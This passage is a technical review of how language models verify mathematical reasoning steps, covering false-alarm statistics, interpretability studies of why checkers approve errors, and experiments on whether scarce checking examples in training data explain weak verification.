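Even a fairly good step checker can perform badly on whole solutions. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and a solution passes only if every step passes. If the false alarms are independent, a correct 20-step solution passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To pass 90% of such solutions, the checker would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

The 36% figure is an estimate that assumes false alarms are independent, and they may not be. A checker that wrongly rejects a certain notation might reject every step in a few sound solutions and none in the rest. If all false alarms were concentrated this way, 95% of sound solutions would pass. Measuring false alarms on whole solutions is therefore safer than calculating them from single steps.

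Suppose the checker also catches 60% of wrong steps, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on individual steps. It rejects a 20-step solution with one wrong step 85% of the time, but often because of a false alarm on one of the 19 right steps. It also rejects 64% of sound 20-step solutions, so its balanced accuracy on whole solutions is only 60%.

If only 20 of 1,000 steps are wrong, the checker catches 12 of them, but it also flags 49 of the 980 right steps. Only 12 of its 61 alarms, about one in five, are genuine. In general, if a fraction *p* of steps are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of genuine alarms is

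*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The checker's overall accuracy is 94.3%, lower than the 98% that a checker would get by always answering "correct". To beat 98%, more than half of the steps it flags must actually be wrong, which in this example requires a false alarm rate below about 1.2%. If the generator improves until only 5 steps in 1,000 are wrong, the false alarm rate must be below 0.3%. Lenient checkers therefore look more accurate as generators improve.

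Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of always giving the more likely verdict. The lenient checker then scores zero, but the useful one scores −3.7 points. The comparison is fairer if half the items are wrong, as in their experiments, or if the measure is balanced accuracy.

Leniency can even be the best policy for a checker judged by plain accuracy, because such a checker should call a step wrong only if it is more likely wrong than right. When 2% of steps are wrong, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely for a wrong step as for a right one. An alarm from the checker above is only 12 times as likely, so a model that expects most steps to be right could notice signs of an error and still reasonably answer "correct". It is not known whether GPT-3.5 was lenient for this reason, but the policy would fail on a test like Ling and colleagues', where half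 the solutions were faulty.

Whether the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged steps. If a person has to read all 61, four-fifths of that effort is wasted. If a program discards them and requests replacements, the checker is more useful, since 99.1% of the steps it accepts are right, up from 98% before checking.

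## What happens inside a model when it gives a verdict

A model may approve a wrong step because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the error. It may instead compute the right result in a part of the network that doesn't influence the verdict, or detect signs of an error that are too weak to make it answer "wrong". The verdict is the same in all three cases, so researchers examine the model's internal activity to tell them apart.

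### Reading a model's activity

As a model processes text, each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head gives each earlier token a weight, which shows how much of that token's information the head uses.

A linear probe is a formula that predicts something, such as whether a solution is correct, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples and test the formula on new ones. If it works, the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it with activation patching, in which they copy part of the activity from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

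### Checking a sum by comparing digits

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, check simple arithmetic. Each model read a word problem that adds two single-digit numbers, then a solution such as "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples". The model had to say in one word whether the reasoning was valid.

The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final answer, or in both. They paired each wrong solution with a correct one, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both solutions correctly. A model that always answers "valid" would score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25%.

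| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Wrong number in the answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The four models usually approved "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples", even though they could do the arithmetic. All four gave the right sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves. The model trained for mathematics was nearly perfect when the equation's result differed from the final answer, but it was the worst of the four when the two matched, as they do in this example.

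The cause seems to be a group of attention heads that compare the digits of the two numbers. Every sum and every planted error lay between 10 and 19, so only the second digit could reveal a mistake. When one number was 13 and the other 16, a head in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B linked the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. When both numbers were wrongly 16, it linked both pairs of digits, just as it did in a correct solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads, and they can detect a difference between two numbers but not an error that appears in both.

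One experiment tested whether these heads affect the verdict by running Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the same wrong number in both places. It replaced the attention weights of six consistency heads with amplified weights from a run where only the equation was wrong. The model then caught many more of the errors, and the other three models also improved significantly.

The models seem to compute the correct sum too late to use it in the check. Probes could read the sum reliably only from the higher layers, but most of the activity that determined the verdict took place in the middle layers, which can't use a result from higher layers in the same pass.

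The researchers then moved the information to where the check could use it. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the equation's result and added it to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. Suppose the text contains the error "5 + 8 = 16". After "5 + 8 = 1", the model is about to predict "3", so its later layers probably contain the correct second digit. The repair makes this information available in an early layer when the model processes the incorrect "6".

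The paper reports that the repair improved the score on solutions with the same wrong number in both places by "around 81%". This almost certainly means percentage points, which would take the score from 12% to about 93%. The paper doesn't specify, but a relative increase of 81% would take it only to about 22%, which wouldn't fit the paper's claim that the repair effectively closes the gap between computing and checking. The repair also worked well on Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama less.

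Timing may not be the whole explanation. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and probes could partly read the right sum from its middle layers, which fits the timing explanation. But probes could also read the sum to some extent from the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught almost none. A model may therefore have the sum early enough and still not use it.

The experiment covers only small models, trivial sums and one-word verdicts. A model that reasons in writing can first write "5 + 8 = 13", which every layer can use on the next pass. The model then only has to compare digits to find the error, which may be one reason why regenerate and compare works. GPT-3.5 could also reason in writing in 2023, so the mechanism seen in the experiment could have contributed to its failures only if GPT-3.5 copied results instead of recalculating them, as Qwen3-8B sometimes did in later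 tests.

### Information that the verdict leaves out

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested whether models hold information that they don't use when they judge full solutions. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems and then judged their own answers. For each judgment, the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no". They also trained a probe on the activity of 32 attention heads at the same moment.

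The comparison of the two scores uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", so it measures the information a checker has regardless of how lenient the checker is.

| Model | Problems | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
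| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The probability of "yes" separates right from wrong solutions fairly well. A model can therefore give "yes" a lower probability for its wrong solutions and still say "yes" to most of them. The probe did better than this probability in five of the six cases, by a wide margin for Llama, so the models' activity contained information that the verdict did not reflect. If a person could review only 5% of Gemma's GSM8K solutions, using the probe to choose them would catch 48.7% of the errors, compared with 26.3% using the probability of "yes".

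However, the probe had the advantage of training on labeled solutions, and it did not transfer well. When the researchers trained it on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target set. The transferred probe did worse than the probability of "yes" in five of six cases. The two setups also differed in numerical precision and permitted answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause of the drop. Gulati and Wunder add that a probe might be detecting what the model believes rather than what is correct, since the two usually agree.

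In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-3B's solutions were wrong, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings reached only 0.67, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. However, a probe can also score well by recognizing hard problems, which models get wrong more often.

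To control for difficulty, they also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe scores of the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65. Across the four models tested this way, the estimate ranges from about 0.54 to 0.69. Much of the original 0.95 therefore probably reflects how hard the problems were.

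Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was right.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to correct the reasoning by changing the model's activity. Removing the direction that the probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Averaging the model's hidden states with those from a correct solution reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but does not cause them. The second result is weak evidence for this, because the averaging made the model's output incoherent, which would have ruined its answers whether or not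 the signal causes errors.

Probes also find information about correctness in reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided long solutions into chunks that each ended in a possible answer, then trained small probes to predict from each chunk's last hidden state whether its answer was right. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter model on logic questions to above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. The probes worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on a reasoning model built from it.

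The reasoning models did not make full use of this information. When the researchers stopped one of them as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right, it wrote 24% less text. Its accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. The model therefore often kept working after its activity already indicated a right answer, but this result doesn't show that it could have caught more of its wrong answers.

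A model's internal activations can also carry signs of an error that its output doesn't mention. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong results in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and had small models continue. Probes trained on the models' activations distinguished these contexts from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for a type of error missing from the probes' training examples. Yet the four models without a reasoning mode never expressed doubt, and the one with it did so in only 1–2% of cases.

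The same probes could not predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. In the runs that measured doubt, the researchers did not ask the models to check the earlier steps, so the models may have been able to report the errors if asked. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models to recheck, but they measured only the effect on final answers and found no clear gain. Planted errors are also often easier to detect than a model's own, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

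### Tracing how a model computed a step

The probes that predict correctness mostly do so for complete solutions or answers. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) studied single steps as Llama 3.1 8B wrote them. They replaced part of each layer with a network trained to do the same job using a small number of active features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They then mapped how the features influenced one another and the output at each step.

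A classifier was trained to detect wrong steps from properties of these maps, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. The table compares its AUROC with that of simpler methods on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the step's average hidden state | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
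| Best of the methods using output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Map of the computation | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The linear probe did barely better than guessing. The high scores in studies of complete solutions therefore don't mean that a probe can identify which step is wrong. The maps did better, but the classifier learned task-specific patterns. When the researchers trained it on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC was only 0.57.

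The maps can sometimes show what caused an error. In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the result by 7 before adding the second 7, and got 98. The map showed strong activity in a feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then reached the right answer, 147.

This is evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake, although the researchers present only a few such examples. The experiment also concerns only the generator. A checker receives the finished step as text, so it doesn't have access to the activity that produced the error.

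### The threshold for saying "wrong"

A model may have enough information to doubt an answer and still approve it because it says "wrong" only when the evidence is strong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured this threshold separately from the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to trivia questions, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

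They measured how well the model distinguishes the two with a formula from psychology:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers approved) − *z*(share of wrong answers approved)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A checker that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones has a *d*′ of zero, however lenient it is. Gemma's *d*′ was 1.67. At that level, a checker with a neutral threshold would approve about 80% of right answers and catch about 80% of wrong ones. Gemma caught only 32% of the wrong ones, so leniency explains much of its failure on this task.

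Some leniency makes sense because three-quarters of Gemma's answers were right. But on the same assumptions, the threshold that maximizes accuracy would approve only about 44% of the wrong answers. Gemma was less lenient towards wrong answers supplied by the researchers and distinguished them from right answers more easily, with a *d*′ of 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question.

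Much of the judgment seems to form before the model receives the request to check. Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe could predict Gemma's verdict from the model's activity at the line break right after the answer, before the instruction to verify it. When they replaced the answer's tokens with average values, *d*′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in a single middle layer, recovered about 74% of the loss. These were factual questions without written reasoning, so the result may not apply to steps in a solution.

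Zhou and colleagues, who tested the stricter prompts for locating errors, found a similar signal in step checking. Their checkers write a paragraph about each step, and the hidden state at the break before each paragraph reflects whether the checker is about to accept the step. The researchers collected faulty solutions that a checker sometimes approved and sometimes rejected at the right step. They subtracted the average hidden state before a wrong approval from the average before a correct rejection. The difference, *d*, points towards greater strictness.

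To steer a checker, they add a multiple of *d* to the hidden state *h* at each paragraph break, then restore its original length:

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ (*h* + *αd*) / ‖*h* + *αd*‖

A larger *α* makes the checker stricter. A second direction, constructed from correct solutions, makes it more lenient. In Qwen3-8B, both directions worked best around layer 22 of 36. On the competition problems in ProcessBench, the checker approved 33.3% fewer faulty solutions at the most effective strictness setting and rejected 56.5% fewer correct solutions at the most effective leniency setting. Each improvement made the opposite kind of mistake more common, as moving a threshold normally does.

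Steering also changed the checker's reasoning. When steered to be stricter, Qwen3-8B recalculated (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 and got the correct result, *x* + 59, instead of accepting *x* + 44 as it had before. So it could find the error but hadn't done the calculation the first time. Changing strictness can therefore affect how carefully a model checks, as well as how much evidence it needs.

To reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, the researchers added a probe that runs before the check and estimates whether the solution is correct. Their method, VerifySteer, makes the checker stricter if the solution is probably wrong and more lenient if it is probably right. It doesn't adjust the hidden state at a paragraph break if that state already points far enough in the chosen direction. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a single check and a majority vote over four checks,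 which takes about four times as much computation. FARE-20B is a model trained specifically to evaluate answers.

| Checker | Test set | Single check | Vote over four checks | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 41.5 | 51.1 |

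With steering, FARE-20B located 37.3% of first errors, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct solutions, up from 76.2%. Moving a single threshold can't normally improve both, so the probe must have supplied information that the checker was not using. Some of that information may have come from the probe's labeled training solutions rather than from what the checker had already computed.

On the hardest problems, neither steering nor the extra information removes most of the weakness. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode still located only 21.5% of first errors in Hard2Verify's olympiad-level solutions, up from 18.0%. Bertolazzi and colleagues showed that, for single-digit sums, the models had the right result and failed to use it. Nobody has shown the same for the errors Qwen3-8B misses in Hard2Verify, and many of them may be beyond its mathematical ability.

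## Whether rarity in training data explains the weakness

Miao and colleagues suggested that models like GPT-3.5 check badly because they learn from text that contains much less checking than solving. Practice at checking would not help a model find errors in mathematics it can't follow, but in 2023 GPT-3.5 failed as a checker on grade-school problems, most of which it could solve.

The rarity explanation combines three claims: that checking is rare in training text, that this rarity makes models worse at checking, and that more examples would fix the problem. Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, multiplying ten-digit numbers is rare in text, but models would probably do it badly even if it were common. And practice can improve a skill whatever made it weak, so if training on more examples improves checking, that doesn't prove that a lack of examples caused the weakness.

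### Why text shows so little checking

As Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*, people who notice a mistake while writing an article delete it instead of correcting it in the next sentence. A reader of the finished text sees 6 × 8 = 48, but not the 46 that the author wrote first.

When a published text is corrected, copies of it may keep the error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a search for known errors in Internet standards, the documents that define how computers exchange data, in a sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Of 2,321 errors with a verified correction, 60 still appeared in pages collected more than a month after someone had reported them. The corrected wording appeared in later pages for only 2 of those 60. Even a corrected passage contains only the right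 wording and doesn't show how anyone found the mistake.

Forum replies that point out errors, referees' reports and discussions of software bugs show people checking work, so researchers have to measure how rare checking is overall.

### Counting checks in mathematical text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) made such a count in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They looked for four habits: verification (testing an intermediate result), backtracking (dropping an approach after finding that it fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal.

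Gandhi and colleagues took 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They used Qwen-2.5-32B, prompted with examples of each behavior, to count how often that behavior occurred in each document. They report that verification and backtracking were infrequent, even though mathematical pages should contain more careful reasoning than most of the web.

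The count covers checks that writers make while solving a problem. It has no separate category for verdicts on finished steps, which a model has to give when asked directly to check reasoning. A model may also see many examples even if the rate is low. If one document in 1,000 contained a check, a billion documents would include a million with checks.

Models that have learned only from such text rarely check their own work unprompted. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model reflected on its reasoning in about 0.6% of cases on MATH problems. Post-training seems to add little for ordinary assistants, since Tsui found hardly any correction markers in typical examples. Yet the pretrained model's hidden states already differed between contexts with and without reflection, so it had learned something about reflection that it rarely expressed in its output.

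### How a task's frequency affects accuracy

The effect of rarity is easier to test on tasks simpler than checking. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested language models on pairs of tasks that take about the same work but differ greatly in how often they appear in text. One pair was sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. They estimated that alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in C4, a large collection of web text. GPT-4 sorted 80% of lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order.

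Sorting numbers served as a control because C4 contains only about 1.5 times as many mentions of descending order as of ascending order. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order. Working in reverse is therefore not hard in itself, so frequency is the likely reason for the gap in sorting words.

Skill at a common task may not carry over to a rare one that uses the same method. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three. Both shifts are fairly common in web text. With a shift of two, which is rare, it decoded 2%. If a model can fail to transfer such a simple method, it might also learn to solve problems without learning to check solutions.

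Unlike these matched pairs, solving and checking take different kinds of work, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from difficulty as well as frequency. McCoy and colleagues also mostly asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and written reasoning can partly make up for a task's rarity in training data. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task.

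The effect returned on harder tasks. When every word on a list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, o1-preview was again better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Rare tasks could also take more tokens. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens on the second task. If checking behaves the same way, its rarity should matter most when a problem is hard or the model has little room to reason.

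Frequency could also affect the verdict directly. McCoy and colleagues describe a model's task with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. When a model's estimate of the fit is uncertain, the more common answer has an advantage. On one cipher test, o1-preview decoded 92% of messages when the hidden sentences were the most probable and 47% when they were the least probable.

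In a direct check, an unsure model will lean towards "correct" if that is the more common verdict in its training text. It could be lenient even after training on many checks, if most of them ended in approval. This extends the argument of McCoy and colleagues, who did not test verdicts.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Ye and colleagues controlled how many mistakes and corrections models saw by training them from scratch on word problems written by a program. In these problems, each quantity depends on others. For example, to calculate the number of backpacks in a school, a model must first find how many rooms the school has and how many backpacks each room contains. The arithmetic is simple, so most failures come from the reasoning. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

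Models that had seen only correct solutions already held the information needed to detect this mistake. Ye and colleagues describe a probe that predicts whether the next quantity is ready to compute. It reads the model's activity just after the model names that quantity. The probe was right 99% of the time across all the quantities in a problem, but it recognized only about 60% of the mistakes the model made. Although the probe needed labeled examples, a version fitted with 0.25% as much data was also 99% accurate overall.

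The lower figure for the model's own mistakes fits the idea that a checker repeats the generator's errors. An earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2024) traces many of these mistakes to the model's internal activity, which represents a quantity as ready to compute when it isn't. A check based on the same activity will miss the mistake. In some cases, a probe could detect the mistake before the model wrote the first line of its solution.

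Detecting mistakes did not help the model much in correcting them. Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite each sentence the probe flagged, with up to ten retries per solution. On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose only from 78% to about 80%.

They then pretrained new models on solutions that contained false starts. Before a step, the text might name a quantity that the solution couldn't compute yet, followed by a marker that means "go back". Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models with more false starts in their data trained on fewer problems. The training problems took at most 15 operations to solve, and the table shows accuracy on problems that took 23.

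| Chance of a false start before each step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.7% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 93.6% |

The false starts did not teach the models to make many mistakes. At the 20% rate, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

Adding the examples after pretraining worked less well. Ye and colleagues took a model that had seen only correct solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on text with a 20% rate of false starts. Depending on the settings, it scored between 63.3% and 79.3%. Training all its parameters on as much text again raised the score to about 88%. They conclude that models learn to detect errors with almost no extra training, but need examples during pretraining to learn to correct them.

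A direct check depends on detecting mistakes, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, models could do this without having read about mistakes. This counts against the idea that models check badly because text contains few errors and corrections. It also seems to contradict Tyen and colleagues, who found models better at fixing known mistakes than at finding them. But the two experiments differ in important ways. Ye and colleagues used problems that allow essentially one kind of mistake, and they read the model's internal activity instead of asking it for a verdict. Their models also had to correct themselves mid-solution, without being told where the mistake was.

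The false starts also may not have taught correction. Ye and colleagues tried a cruder version in which the false start was the opening of a later step, which was sometimes a valid next step. At the 20% rate, accuracy was 91.0%, almost as high as with real mistakes. The examples may have taught the model which steps to leave until later, so that it made fewer mistakes. At the 50% rate, the crude version lowered accuracy to 61.1%.

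*Reviser* (2026) describes a related experiment on web text, using models that can delete words as well as write them. When the researchers inserted a repeated token into a text, models trained on examples with deletions had about an 85% chance of removing it. A comparable model trained without such examples never did. But the finished texts were no less repetitive, so the models had learned to remove obvious slips without writing better text overall.

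### Corrections without added examples

Ordinary web text may already contain enough checking for a model to learn something from it. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI examined this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They used 40 versions saved at different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters. They gave each version a question and a faulty solution followed by "Wait,", and had it continue the text.

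The test covered six problem sets, for a total of 240 combinations of model and set. In 231 of them, the model overcame a planted error and reached the right answer at least once. When the errors were the models' own, this happened in 154 of 240. The standard was easy to meet, since one right answer was enough and the GSM8K set alone contained 9,070 planted errors. Shah and colleagues also counted any right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error.

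The trend during training is more informative. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute was 0.84 on GSM8K with planted errors, but only 0.26 on the models' own errors. The second test was harder, though, because it used only questions that every saved version of the same size had failed.

Shah and colleagues also compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with the words "Wait, I made a mistake". The results followed a simple formula:

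accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*

Here *e* is how often the model points out an error after "Wait,", *a* is its accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and *b* is its accuracy when there is no prompt and it doesn't mention an error. For example, if *e* is 40%, *a* is 60% and *b* is 20%, accuracy with "Wait," is 36%. Once a model had noticed an error, it did as well as when the prompt admitted one. Failure to notice errors therefore held it back, as in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues.

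Another test by Shah and colleagues suggests a different way in which training text could weaken checking. After a faulty argument, the models usually gave the wrong answer it led to a higher probability than the right one. The researchers call this a local consistency bias. In most documents, the conclusion agrees with the argument before it, so a model trained to predict text learns to continue an argument rather than dispute it. The bias shrank during training and almost disappeared in some versions of the largest model.

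Shah and colleagues added no corrections to the training text, so the models must have learned to recover from errors in some other way. They may have learned from checks already on web pages, or they may have become better at solving the problems in general. More training exposes a model to more of these checks and also improves its general problem solving, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

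### Training a model to check

If a lack of examples is the problem, training a model on checks should help. Lightman and colleagues trained a checker on human judgments of steps, but they compared it with another trained checker, and that comparison doesn't show how much either gained from training.

*Learning to Check* (2024) reports results before and after training. The researchers suspected a lack of practice at checking because models checked worse than their solving ability would predict. GPT-3.5 solved 75.9% of GSM8K problems. If it could correctly judge every solution to those problems and guessed on the rest, about 88% of its checks would be right, but only 70% were. The 88% estimate may be too high, because wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems.

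The researchers collected about 4,500 wrong and 2,000 right solutions to GSM8K training problems. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step checks of the wrong solutions, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 wrote checks of the right ones. The checks covered whether each step had a sensible goal, whether its formula matched the problem, and whether its calculation was correct. The researchers read 50 of GPT-4's checks and judged 43 perfect; only 2 failed to find the error.

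The researchers then fine-tuned two LLaMA-2 models on a mixture of ordinary solutions and 4,000 checks. One version learned to check the whole solution and another to check each step, both without written reasoning. A third learned to reason about each step before judging it. The test used 100 right and 100 wrong solutions. For comparison, the models without this fine-tuning judged whole solutions with a few examples in the prompt.

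| Model | Way of checking | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions caught | Balanced accuracy | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | Whole solution | 74% | 35% | 54.5% | Not tested |
| 7B, trained | Whole solution, no reasoning | 84% | 63% | 73.5% | 28% |
| 7B, trained | Each step, no reasoning | 80% | 65% | 72.5% | 22% |
| 7B, trained | Each step, with reasoning | 63% | 77% | 70.0% | 30% |
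| 13B, untrained | Whole solution | 69% | 49% | 59.0% | Not tested |
| 13B, trained | Whole solution, no reasoning | 61% | 83% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 13B, trained | Each step, no reasoning | 76% | 79% | 77.5% | 32% |
| 13B, trained | Each step, with reasoning | 80% | 83% | 81.5% | 48% |

Training raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 22.5 points in the 13B model and by 15.5 to 19 points in the 7B model. With 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, the standard error of each score is about 3 points, so gains this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Locating errors remained harder than detecting them. The best checker rejected 83 of the 100 wrong solutions but identified the first wrong step in only 48.

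The proportion of right and wrong solutions in the training data also mattered a lot. In another experiment with the 13B model, the researchers kept the number of checks at 4,000 and changed only this proportion. The last column is calculated from the other two results.

| Wrong and right solutions in training | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
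| 2,000 and 2,000 | 93.6% | 36.2% | 64.9% |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | 88.0% | 47.0% | 67.5% |
| 3,500 and 500 | 84.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% |
| 3,700 and 300 | 78.9% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| 4,000 and 0 | 46.1% | 88.1% | 67.1% |

An even split made the checker lenient because most individual steps were still right, with 9,260 checks of right steps and only 2,000 of wrong ones. A model can therefore be trained on thousands of checks and still approve most errors if most of those checks end in approval, as the argument from Bayes' rule predicts. The shortage in ordinary text may be more of checks that find a mistake than of checks in general, but the count by Gandhi and colleagues doesn't show how many checks found one.

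Newer models also benefit from training. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check answers to questions that require several facts from supplied documents. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, when one passage names the director and another gives the birthplace. A larger model planted an error in two-thirds of the roughly 11,500 training examples. When the checker rejected a step, it explained the problem and suggested a correction, and the generator could retry up to three times.

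Across five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 76.7% without checking. When the generators checked their own steps without special training, it fell to 75.2%. With the trained checker, it was 8.8 points higher than with the best alternative. These scores are for final answers, so they reflect the quality of the checker's suggestions as well as its verdicts. The checker was also a separate model from most of the generators, which may have reduced shared errors.

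### Examples, working or reward

The gains in these studies could come from the examples, from the reasoning that a trained checker writes out, or from some other part of the training. In *Learning to Check*, written reasoning explains little of the gain. Models that gave verdicts without it still gained 13 to 19 points. Among the models that checked step by step, the larger one gained 4 points from written reasoning and the smaller one lost 2.5.

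The checks may not explain the trained models' whole gain over the untrained ones, however. Training also included thousands of GSM8K solutions, so the models may have become better at checking partly because they became better at solving problems. The researchers trained another model on solutions alone, but they compared only its final answers and didn't test its checking. The smaller models could also have learned some mathematics from the explanations of GPT-4, which wrote many of the checks and scored 89% on the checking test.

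Gandhi and colleagues separated the effect of examples from the effects of working and reward more carefully, although they measured how well models solved problems rather than how well they checked reasoning. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar, low level and received the same rewards, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already verified results and backtracked often, while Llama did so much less.

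The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did at least as well as Qwen. When they replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length, Llama's score stayed at about 30–35%, so the extra text alone did not help. Solutions that showed the same habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. The reward alone was not enough for Llama, and the examples seem to have given it a habit that the reward could then strengthen.

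In the last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues used mathematical web pages instead of Countdown solutions. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath into a set with the four habits and a set with almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions with reasoning and answers, and each came to 8.3 million tokens. The researchers then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other before applying the same reinforcement learning. Llama did about as well as Qwen after training on the set with the habits, but improved little after training on the other.

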